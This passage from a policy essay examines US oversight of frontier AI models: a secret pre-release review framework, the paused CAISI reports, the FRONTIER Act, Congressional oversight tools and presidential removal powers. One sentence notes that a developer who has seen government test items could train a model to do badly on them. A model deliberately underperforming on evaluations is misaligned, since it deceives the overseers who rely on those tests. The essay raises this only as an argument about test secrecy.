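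In the Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner had already explained how secrecy could hide favouritism. In Conner's hypothetical example, the administration names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, refuses the Democratic National Committee, and tells nobody. There is no public evidence of anything like this. But roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, according to De Mooy, and the government has not published their names or the criteria for choosing them.

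On 9 September, 28 groups, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked President Trump to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works. They also argued that sharing the text only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up planning its first large model therefore can't tell whether to allow for a month's delay.

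Protect Democracy had requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records, and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the first response was 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. The two sides then reached an agreement, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

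In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index, which describes each record without revealing its contents:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- The record covering the legal authority for it is a draft executive order from May, which the government treats as confidential advice to the president.
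- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it took these names from confidential customer lists.

One of the government's grounds for withholding the framework is the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified information, but in August its official implied to Axios that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it afterwards. The 2009 order allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official takes part personally. Or the framework may contain parts of the secret threshold. The government could then black out those parts and release the rest, but it says it can't reasonably separate out anything for release.

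The government also cites a 2015 law that protects cyber threat information companies share with it. That seems an odd basis for withholding rules that officials wrote themselves. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds in the documents it reviewed in early November.

The White House has been more open about the separate Accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that it published the deadlines the companies accepted in December. Those deadlines bind the companies, at least morally, whereas the framework would show what officials may do.

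### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI used to publish assessments of what models could do and how they compared. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing them while the administration carried out the new executive order, though testing continued inside the government. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials saw this as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over testing. OpenAI and other companies argued for preserving CAISI's role.

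The instruction sounded temporary, but the order's August deadline passed, and in November the Associated Press reported that the office was still not publishing its research. CAISI did help issue the October guidance for developers, so the halt seems to affect findings about models more than general advice.

The halt also left developers to report CAISI's findings. When Anthropic announced that CAISI had found its safeguards extraordinarily strong, nobody could compare that claim with CAISI's own report. Security can justify withholding a list of successful attacks, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold a conclusion that the developer is free to quote.

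### Publishing thresholds but not tests

De Mooy proposes that the government publish what triggers a review and keep the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The rules specified key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computers, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

The closest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and several American proposals have used 10²⁶. De Mooy treats such thresholds only as a first screen. Developers can stay just below the threshold, and further training can add dangerous abilities with very little computation. The government would also have to publish which kinds of capability count and how much evidence it needs.

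Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but concedes that secrecy about the tests has a real purpose. An adversary who knew the benchmark could work out which attacks the government can detect, and a developer who had seen the test items could train a model to do badly on them. Both dangers come mainly from revealing the items themselves. OpenAI already publishes a description of what makes a model's cyber abilities "Critical", and attackers would learn almost nothing new from an equally general description by the NSA.

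An exact pass mark would be riskier, since it would show what the testers look for and encourage developers to stop just short of it. A general description avoids that problem but leaves the NSA more room for interpretation. I think the government should accept that tradeoff, provided someone outside the NSA can check how the agency applies the description.

### Publishing decisions with a secret annex

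Officials could also publish each decision and put the sensitive evidence in a classified annex. De Mooy would limit officials to five outcomes: proceed, proceed with conditions, deploy to a limited group, delay for a set time to gather evidence, or restrict the model under a named law. Each decision would come with written reasons, and officials could black out only what national security required.

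Security officials can reply that the public half reveals sensitive information. If the government announces that it has restricted an unreleased model, thieves learn which company to target, and a foreign intelligence service may be able to combine several harmless-looking explanations into something useful. These risks are a good reason to delay some announcements, but they would not have justified much secrecy in June, when every Anthropic customer could see that Fable 5 was no longer available.

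Writing two versions also takes time, which is a problem in an emergency, and officials will be tempted to move anything embarrassing into the annex. The 2009 order forbids classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment. Readers of the public version can't tell whether officials have obeyed it, so someone independent has to read both versions.

### Letting outsiders see the secrets

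The government can clear outsiders to read classified evidence. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body whose members have access to classified programmes, examined the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which officials had defended as vital. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

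But the board did this work only after Edward Snowden had leaked the programme's existence. Snowden had a clearance, so security officials can fairly point out that each additional person with a clearance could leak too. Even a reviewer who never handles a model's weights may read test results that include working attacks.

Clearances also give the agency some control over its reviewers. It can delay granting a clearance, decide that a reviewer has no need to know about an awkward test, and check what the reviewer wants to publish. A law could give the holders of a few named positions automatic access to all the evidence behind a release decision. It could also let reviewers publish their conclusion without the agency's approval, even if they can say only that "the evidence does not support this hold". Outside evaluators of models will need similar rights. A president can still disable a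 board by removing its members, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed three members and left the board without a quorum.

### Setting dates for disclosure

Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials already set a date or event for declassifying each document. If they can't choose an earlier one, they normally set a date ten years away, or up to 25 years away if the information is sensitive enough. Those periods suit spy satellites better than AI models, which developers replace within months. An agency that holds a model for review could instead be required to disclose its reasons perhaps 90 days after the model's public release.

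A short fixed period would sometimes be dangerous. Power stations and hospitals can take years to replace vulnerable equipment, and testers may want to reuse a good test on the next model. Officials would therefore need a way to extend the period for particular passages. De Mooy suggests a public log of extensions, which would at least show whether officials were extending everything.

The lists of trusted partners are a harder case. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 to the general public in July, so by October, keeping its first users secret no longer protected early access to the model. But some of those companies may already have early access to its successors, and attackers could use a published list to work out where to look for those models. The government could publish its selection criteria immediately and the names later, leaving out any company that shows that being named would put it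 in specific danger.

### Recording that a decision exists

Even when officials can't publish a decision, they could disclose that they made one. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes this mainly for companies that build or use AI. Under its scheme, the contents of a decision record can be kept secret, but never its existence. The public learns who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it beforehand and what happened, along with a reason and a time limit for anything withheld. De Mooy asks the government for something similar, including yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

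The index in the Protect Democracy case suggests how useful this could be. The public learned only through that lawsuit that the government was still clearing partners in mid-September, well after the disputes of June. The index shows this without including any test results or partners' names.

Sometimes the existence of a review is sensitive. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an entry saying that a model is under review could reveal an unannounced product, move share prices and attract spies. Officials could hold back the entry until the model's release or for six months, whichever came first. Yearly totals protect secrets better but leave the public less informed, as the incomplete figures on software flaws showed.

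A register also works only if officials admit that they have made a decision, and the White House would not admit this about GPT-5.6. To cover such cases, the rule would have to apply to requests as well as orders, and require developers to record the ones they receive.

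## What a legislature can authorize, forbid and inspect

A president who orders officials to keep such a register can cancel the order at any time, but a statute lasts until Congress changes it and can bind developers as well as officials. Congress can also control the executive by restricting funding, setting expiry dates on legal powers, requiring reports and conducting investigations, though presidents have found ways around all of these.

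The FRONTIER Act, which Leicht favours, is the most developed attempt to legislate. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action by early September. The bill will die if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

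The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties grow with its size, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it:

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the past three years | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Publish a report on each new model's risks; report serious incidents |
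| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed IVO to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The tiers spare smaller companies some expense, but a company's size is only a rough guide to how dangerous its models are. A developer that had spent $900 million could release a model with serious hacking abilities without a published framework or an outside audit. Commerce could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

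### Creating an office

An agency created by statute is harder to redirect than one that exists only at a president's discretion. The FRONTIER Act assigns most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The Under Secretary would also license the IVOs, collect developers' reports and read the passages that developers redact from the public versions.

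But the bill barely establishes this office. It introduces the Under Secretary in a one-sentence definition that gives the appointment to the Commerce Secretary. The Senate confirms Commerce's other under secretaries but would have no vote on this one. The bill authorises no money for the office and no special pay for technical experts. It provides for fees from developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

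A Commerce Secretary who appointed nobody to the office could also put off outside assessment indefinitely, because very large developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one. The bill's limits on state laws would still apply immediately, because they don't depend on the office and have no delayed start.

An earlier draft dealt with this better. Obernolte and Trahan published the 269-page draft, called the Great American AI Act, in June, and *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from it. The draft would have written CAISI into law, with $100 million a year for three years and extra freedom to pay experts well, whereas the FRONTIER Act never mentions CAISI. The Commerce Secretary would also have appointed CAISI's director, according to DLA Piper's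 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft therefore offered no more independence from the department, but it did offer an existing staff and a budget.

Obernolte has a separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, for CAISI. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million a year through 2032, which Obernolte called insufficient. He proposed raising the figure to $100 million and removing a cap on the number of technical experts, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. If Congress passed both of his bills as they stand, Commerce's AI office with regulatory powers would have no budget of its own, while the funding would go to CAISI, which would have little power.

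In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced rival bills that would forbid advanced AI development by default and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), developers could not train or release advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. Developers would then have a strong reason to want the department running. But the bills would also give the president a great deal of power, because a president who wanted to keep the pause could do so by leaving posts empty.

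Presidents can also fill offices without Senate confirmation. The Bulwark's *American Intelligence Is in Crisis. Where's Congress?* recounts that in June, Trump withdrew Jay Clayton's nomination as Director of National Intelligence and installed the housing finance official Bill Pulte as acting director. For weeks, until Clayton took over in August, the intelligence agencies were led by someone the Senate had not confirmed for that job. A law can limit this by specifying who may serve temporarily and for how long.

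### Limiting the president and the states

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bar the president and the rest of the executive branch from restricting a model on that ground in any other way. Congress passed a similar rule in 1978, when it made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, together with the criminal wiretap laws, the "exclusive means" of electronic surveillance inside the country. After September 2001, President Bush had the NSA intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders the Act required. His lawyers argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorized military force against al-Qaeda.

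The FRONTIER Act addresses that argument by providing that no other law would count as permission to restrict a model unless it expressly referred to the bill's emergency section. A developer could sue over an unauthorised restriction, and the clause covers "any action" that has the purpose or effect of limiting a model. That wording might cover even a request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, although a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may not sue.

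The phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves a larger gap. The June letter to Anthropic cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the technology. A future Commerce Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the limit doesn't apply. A judge might disagree if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive, but the developer would have to prove that it was, perhaps without seeing the classified evidence. Congress could close most of this gap by applying the limit to every national security restriction on a model's release, whatever reason officials give.

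The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect children and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers.

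State officials matter here because the president can't dismiss them. The bill keeps a role for state attorneys general, who could request developers' reports and sue developers for violations. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to pause until the federal case ended. A weak federal settlement could then leave the state with nothing to pursue.

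### Controlling the money

When Congress authorizes $100 million for an office, the office gets the money only if Congress also provides it in a separate appropriations law. The wording of that law can leave the amount open. For 2026, Congress gave CAISI "up to" $10 million, which sets a maximum but no minimum.

Even when Congress sets a fixed sum, the administration may not spend it. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers a request to cancel it. In August 2025 the White House asked to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so late in the budget year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding most of it while a lawsuit continued. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House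 science committee from January, complains that agencies are withholding money Congress told them to spend, and she wants spending laws to be more prescriptive.

Congress can also forbid an agency to spend money on a particular activity. This is one of its strongest tools, because the ban needs no new regulator and officials who knowingly break it risk prosecution. But the executive may find money elsewhere. In the mid-1980s Congress barred the intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. White House staff then funded the rebels with donations from foreign governments and profits from secret arms sales to Iran.

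An agency overseeing frontier AI has a simpler way around its budget, because developers can supply what it would otherwise have to buy. To get its models back on sale, Anthropic promised the government computing power and staff time for testing. Agencies generally need permission from Congress to accept such help, but the Commerce Department already has broad authority to accept gifts. If developers provide most of the computing power for official testing, Congress loses some control over how much testing officials do and why. Congress could at least require agencies to declare the value of these contributions and count it as part of their budgets.

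### Setting expiry dates

An expiry date makes officials justify a power again if they want to keep it. It works best when someone else must agree to the renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents routinely do. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have a similar weakness, because the Commerce Secretary could renew them.

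Congress also has to choose which provisions should expire. The June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, as the title of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) indicates. The FRONTIER Act has no such time limit. If the federal office never worked properly, states would have regained their powers automatically under the draft, but under the Act they would need Congress to pass a new law. A sensible rule is to put expiry dates on the executive's new powers and on the limits it imposes on others, but not on audits and reporting duties.

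Letting a useful power expire does harm. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies, lapsed on 14 June 2026 after Congress failed to agree on an extension. The Bulwark argues that the lapse weakened the country just as AI-driven cyberattacks became more likely, and blames Trump for tying the renewal to an unrelated bill on voter identification. Both sides can use a deadline to demand concessions. A power over dangerous models would need a renewal date well before its expiry date, so that Congress had time to debate it without letting it lapse.

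### Reports, complaints and investigations

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, describes two ways for Congress to watch agencies. In "police patrols", committees inspect a sample of an agency's work for problems. With "fire alarms", Congress gives citizens and interest groups information and a way to complain, then steps in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because this method takes less of their time, finds problems voters care about and lets the members who solve them take credit.

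Parts of the FRONTIER Act rely on outsiders to complain when something looks wrong. Developers would have to publish risk reports and edited versions of their audits, which researchers, rivals and journalists could check. This doesn't work for the NSA's classified tests, because hardly anyone outside the agency could tell that a test was bad. The developer might suspect it, but has reasons to stay quiet. Congress therefore has to inspect these tests routinely, even though the work wins few votes and the inspectors can seldom discuss their findings.

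A duty to report works best when the law fixes the date, the contents and the recipient. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Commerce Department three days to send each emergency order to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and both chambers' Judiciary committees. The department would also report at least twice a year on its use of the power to issue these orders. An agency can satisfy such a duty with very little information, as the published figures on software flaws showed. The bill's annual report on safety incidents would leave out companies' names and anything that might harm national security.

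None of the four committees is an intelligence committee. If the NSA's classified tests led to an order, the committees that oversee Commerce would receive it, while those that oversee the NSA would be better placed to question the tests. A recent inquiry into chip smuggling shows how awkward this division can be. In late November the Republican majority removed the House Intelligence Committee from joint interviews with Nvidia's chief executive and promised a separate classified session. The committee's senior Democrat objected, and a spokesperson said the chairman had not yet formally requested that session, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). The chairman's worry that classified information could slip into the open part of the inquiry is reasonable, but members who hear only half of the evidence may miss how it fits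 together.

Committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The chair of the main House investigative committee needs only to consult the senior member of the other party before issuing one. Enforcing a subpoena against an official is harder, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone Congress has held in contempt, and a civil lawsuit can take years. The House subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear his testimony until June 2021. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that the White House counsel has warned one incoming chair that his investigations could amount to "blatant criminality".

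Developers are easier to investigate than the White House because they can't claim executive privilege and they have their own copies of the letters, messages and meeting notes about their models. Congress could learn what Commerce told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI. OpenAI's answers wouldn't reveal what officials said to one another or the contents of classified tests, but they could show whether a request officials called voluntary came with a threat.

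### Overseeing secret programmes

The law requires the intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". The committees can examine classified programmes, and they write the yearly bill that authorises the agencies' work. But the president may limit reports on the most sensitive covert actions to eight people: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two committees. They usually hear such reports without their staff.

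After a briefing on Bush's surveillance programme in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney. He said that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not properly evaluate the programme because he was unable to consult anyone. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe. The White House could later say that it had informed Congress, but it had made sure that the members it informed could do little.

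Frontier models make expert help more important for legislators. When the NSA's director told Senator Warner that Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified systems within hours, Warner needed to know what access the model had started with and whether an older model would have done as well. Few legislators would think to ask these questions, and even fewer could judge the answers. The Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 staff, could have advised them, but Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The Government Accountability Office has since built a science team, which helps, but that team also serves the rest of Congress on subjects from vaccines to satellites.

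An agency can also choose which committee to tell. The intelligence committees are told about hacking operations that count as covert action, while the armed services committees are told about military cyber operations. The NSA works closely with US Cyber Command, so both kinds of operation could use the same frontier model. A law about such models could require agencies to report each significant use to both sets of committees, whatever legal label they give it.

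Even diligent committee members may be unable to warn their colleagues. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall said publicly that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted one section of the PATRIOT Act, but they couldn't say that the government was using it to collect nearly everyone's telephone records. The administration had written a classified explanation for all members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House before the vote to renew the section.

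### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a much stronger overseer of a secret technology, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created it with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee fully and currently informed. A 1954 law extended that duty to the Defense Department, so one committee could question both the civilians who made nuclear weapons and the officers who held them.

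Unlike most joint committees, it could also send bills to the floor of both chambers. By the 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission needed Congress to pass a bill from the committee each year before it could receive its money. The committee's members served for many years, and its staff had clearances and got to know the subject well. An official who gave the committee a poor answer would face the same people over the next budget.

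The committee's inspections could change policy. In late 1960 several members toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear weapons on allied aircraft with very little to prevent unauthorised use, in one case only an American sentry with a rifle. Their secret report in February 1961 urged better safeguards, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for the weapons in Europe. Weapons scientists had already been working on such locks, so the committee wasn't solely responsible. But nobody outside the government knew enough to complain, and the problem came to light because legislators with clearances inspected the bases.

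The committee's closeness to its subject eventually became a weakness. It pushed for the hydrogen bomb and promoted nuclear power while overseeing the agency that was supposed to make nuclear power safe. By the 1970s many members of Congress thought it was too friendly to the industry, and in 1977 Congress abolished it and divided its work among several committees. A permanent AI committee could also become too friendly to the industry it oversees if its members came mainly from districts with data centres or began to see American developers as national champions.

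Congress could not recreate all of the committee's power today. Some nuclear agreements with other countries could not take effect until they had been before Congress for a set period, and under a 1958 law the two chambers could block certain military ones without the president's signature. The Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case that arose after the House voted to cancel a decision letting a former student, Jagdish Rai Chadha, stay in the country. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and presenting it to the president.

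A committee can't have a binding vote on whether Commerce may hold back a model. A law can still make officials notify Congress and wait before acting, but blocking the action takes a new law, which the president can veto. Arms sales have worked this way since the 1980s, and Congress has never stopped one this way. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed them all.

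Congress can grant the executive a power for a limited time, so that extending it requires a new law. For instance, a hold on a model could end after 60 days unless both chambers voted to extend it. *Chadha* allows this, but a slow or divided Congress might let a justified hold expire. This approach would suit a rare and drastic measure better than routine decisions about early access.

### Whether to legislate before a crisis

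Leicht would accept a flawed law now because he expects more power to move to the executive while Congress works on a better one. LawAI, a legal research institute, also wants legislation quickly, because officials used powers not designed for frontier AI and gave the affected company no due process.

Leicht's main example is the PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. The Senate passed it by 98 votes to 1, and it greatly widened the government's powers to search and eavesdrop. But even this rushed law contained a check, because sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made fourteen of them permanent, but the provision used for the bulk collection of telephone records was one of the two that kept an expiry date. That deadline gave Congress an occasion to end the bulk collection in 2015, after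 the Snowden leaks. The Act supports Leicht's point about haste, and it also suggests that good clauses should be drafted before the next emergency.

The intelligence reforms of the 1970s are evidence against him, because they gave more power to legislators and judges, although they came late and in response to a crisis. In December 1974 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. A Senate committee under Frank Church then investigated for more than a year and found, among other things, that American companies had for decades given the NSA copies of international telegrams. Congress set up its two permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977 and passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

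The two crises exposed different dangers, and people want to give the government more power after an attack but restrain it after an abuse of power. The Church reforms also followed a long investigation, whereas Congress wrote the PATRIOT Act in weeks. A large cyberattack by an AI model would probably lead to something like the PATRIOT Act. A revelation that officials had used early access to spy on political opponents might lead to another Church Committee. Nobody can choose which comes first, which is a good reason to set some limits beforehand.

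A law passed before an emergency can still fail to disperse power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, gave civilians control of the bombs, but one clause let presidents hand them back to the military. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has similar weaknesses. It would limit state regulators immediately and permanently, while a Commerce Secretary could leave the federal office meant to replace them without a head. If that happened, the law would have removed some of the few regulators outside the president's control. The bill's limits on the president count in its favour, but they cover only some kinds of restriction.

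Waiting seems to have improved the bill in at least one way. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Meanwhile, the executive has kept its testing framework secret and put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, much as Leicht feared.

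Congress could easily fix the flaws that matter most. It could delay the limits on state laws until the federal office has a confirmed head, a budget and at least one licensed IVO, and it could make those limits expire after a few years. Even a crude early law would probably spread power if it included these changes. The case for passing one quickly is much weaker without them.

### The Congress that takes office in January

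Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto would take the votes of about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, if every member voted and all the Democrats agreed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the AI industry and has encouraged it to police itself. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies some openings for bipartisan laws but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

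Democratic senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat expected to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for safety standards, continuous testing and reports of serious failures. In October she and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton and the White House science office, asking the administration to make sure that CAISI had enough money and expertise, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. Congress sets CAISI's budget, so from January Cantwell and her colleagues will be able to provide much of what the letter requested themselves.

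Congress can reorganise its own committees without the president's approval, but Democrats disagree about how to do it. Senators Ruben Gallego and Ben Ray Luján each asked in September for a Senate select committee, a special panel outside the usual committee structure. Luján argues in MeriTalk's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* that AI is moving faster than Congress's technical capacity. John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal in November. Chris Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers.

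Much of the resistance comes from people who would lose jurisdiction. Ted Cruz, the Republican who now chairs Senate Commerce, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports. Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Lau and colleagues relay reports that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel, which Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had not ruled out. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee.

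Supporters have tried to reassure the existing committees by proposing panels with less power. Luján's panel would hold hearings, gather expertise and recommend policies. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that Van Hollen's would leave legislation to the current committees. Neither panel would have the control over bills and budgets that made officials take the atomic energy committee seriously. A weaker panel could still be worthwhile if it had subpoena power, technical staff with security clearances and a right to see both the NSA's tests and Commerce's decisions, but without these it would mostly add hearings.

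The House has a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties. They plan to investigate AI system failures and advise Congress on how to respond. A caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so this one will depend on what companies and officials choose to tell it.

The new leaders will also have to decide how much of this work to do in public. In 2023 Schumer held nine closed forums on AI at which technology executives spoke to senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the Senate never released a full record, so outsiders could not check what the companies had claimed. They also think the secrecy contributed to the failure of the legislation that followed, though Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the talks. Classified tests need closed sessions, but Congress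 could discuss in public whether developers should have to hire auditors, which would let people who know the subject point out mistakes before they became law.

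## Courts, emergency orders and officials the president can remove

A new Under Secretary, a better-funded CAISI and a team of testers at the NSA would all work for the same president. If he can dismiss anyone who disagrees with him, requiring three approvals within the executive branch may be little more of a check than requiring one. For most of the past century, Congress could partly avoid this problem by giving power to commissions whose members the president could fire only for serious failings. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended most of that protection.

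### Independent agencies after Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The law let him remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these and instead told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. A district judge ruled for her, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 Supreme Court decision that upheld this restriction.

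The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must therefore be able to remove the people who exercise it for him. In his view, the commission exercises that power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court.

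His main argument is that putting one president in charge makes for accountability, because voters know whom to blame. This applies to AI too, because voters could do little about an independent commission that cleared a dangerous model or held back a valuable one for no good reason.

A commission that licensed frontier models would write and enforce rules, so the president could almost certainly fire its members at will. According to DLA Piper (2026), the dissenting justices listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an obvious model for a body that licenses dangerous technology, among the agencies the ruling exposes to such firings. Congress can still give a licensing commission several members, require them to have technical qualifications and make their appointments subject to Senate confirmation. A president who fired a member over a decision about a model would then have to find a replacement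 the Senate would accept or leave the seat empty.

The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception. In a related case, *Trump v. Cook*, it voted five to four to deny Trump a stay in his attempt to remove a Fed governor. The argument for treating the Fed differently is that it resembles the national banks of the early republic, and an AI regulator has no such predecessor.

Roberts also accepted that some offices Congress creates may have no executive power. The Government Accountability Office already works on this basis. Its head, who serves a 15-year term, can audit the people who carry out the laws. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that he can't carry them out himself because only Congress can remove him. Congress can therefore have decisions about frontier models reviewed by an official the president can't remove, but it probably can't give that official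 the power to make those decisions or block a release.

### The watchdogs Trump dismissed

Inspectors general audit spending and investigate wrongdoing inside federal agencies. Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email in January 2025, four days after he took office, including the one at the Defense Department. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that Trump had broken the law. She did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

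The notice rule may well survive *Slaughter*, because it only delays a dismissal. It failed because the president faced no consequences for breaking it. Congress could let a dismissed inspector general keep full access to records for the full 30 days. An inspector investigating a secret release hold could use that time to finish a report or take the evidence to Congress. A president might object that even this interferes with the removal power, and the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

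The law that created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board didn't say that the president needed a reason to remove a member. After the president dismissed three Democratic members, two of them sued. In May 2025 a judge ruled that Congress had implied this requirement, because the board's job was to check the executive. An appeals court soon put the ruling on hold.

The board needs three of its five members for a quorum, so Trump could stop it from acting by leaving seats empty. Congress could lower the quorum, or let the staff finish and publish any inquiry already under way. But a lower quorum could allow a president to leave one ally to act alone, and the one member Trump left in place was a Republican.

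### Whether separate agencies still slow abuse

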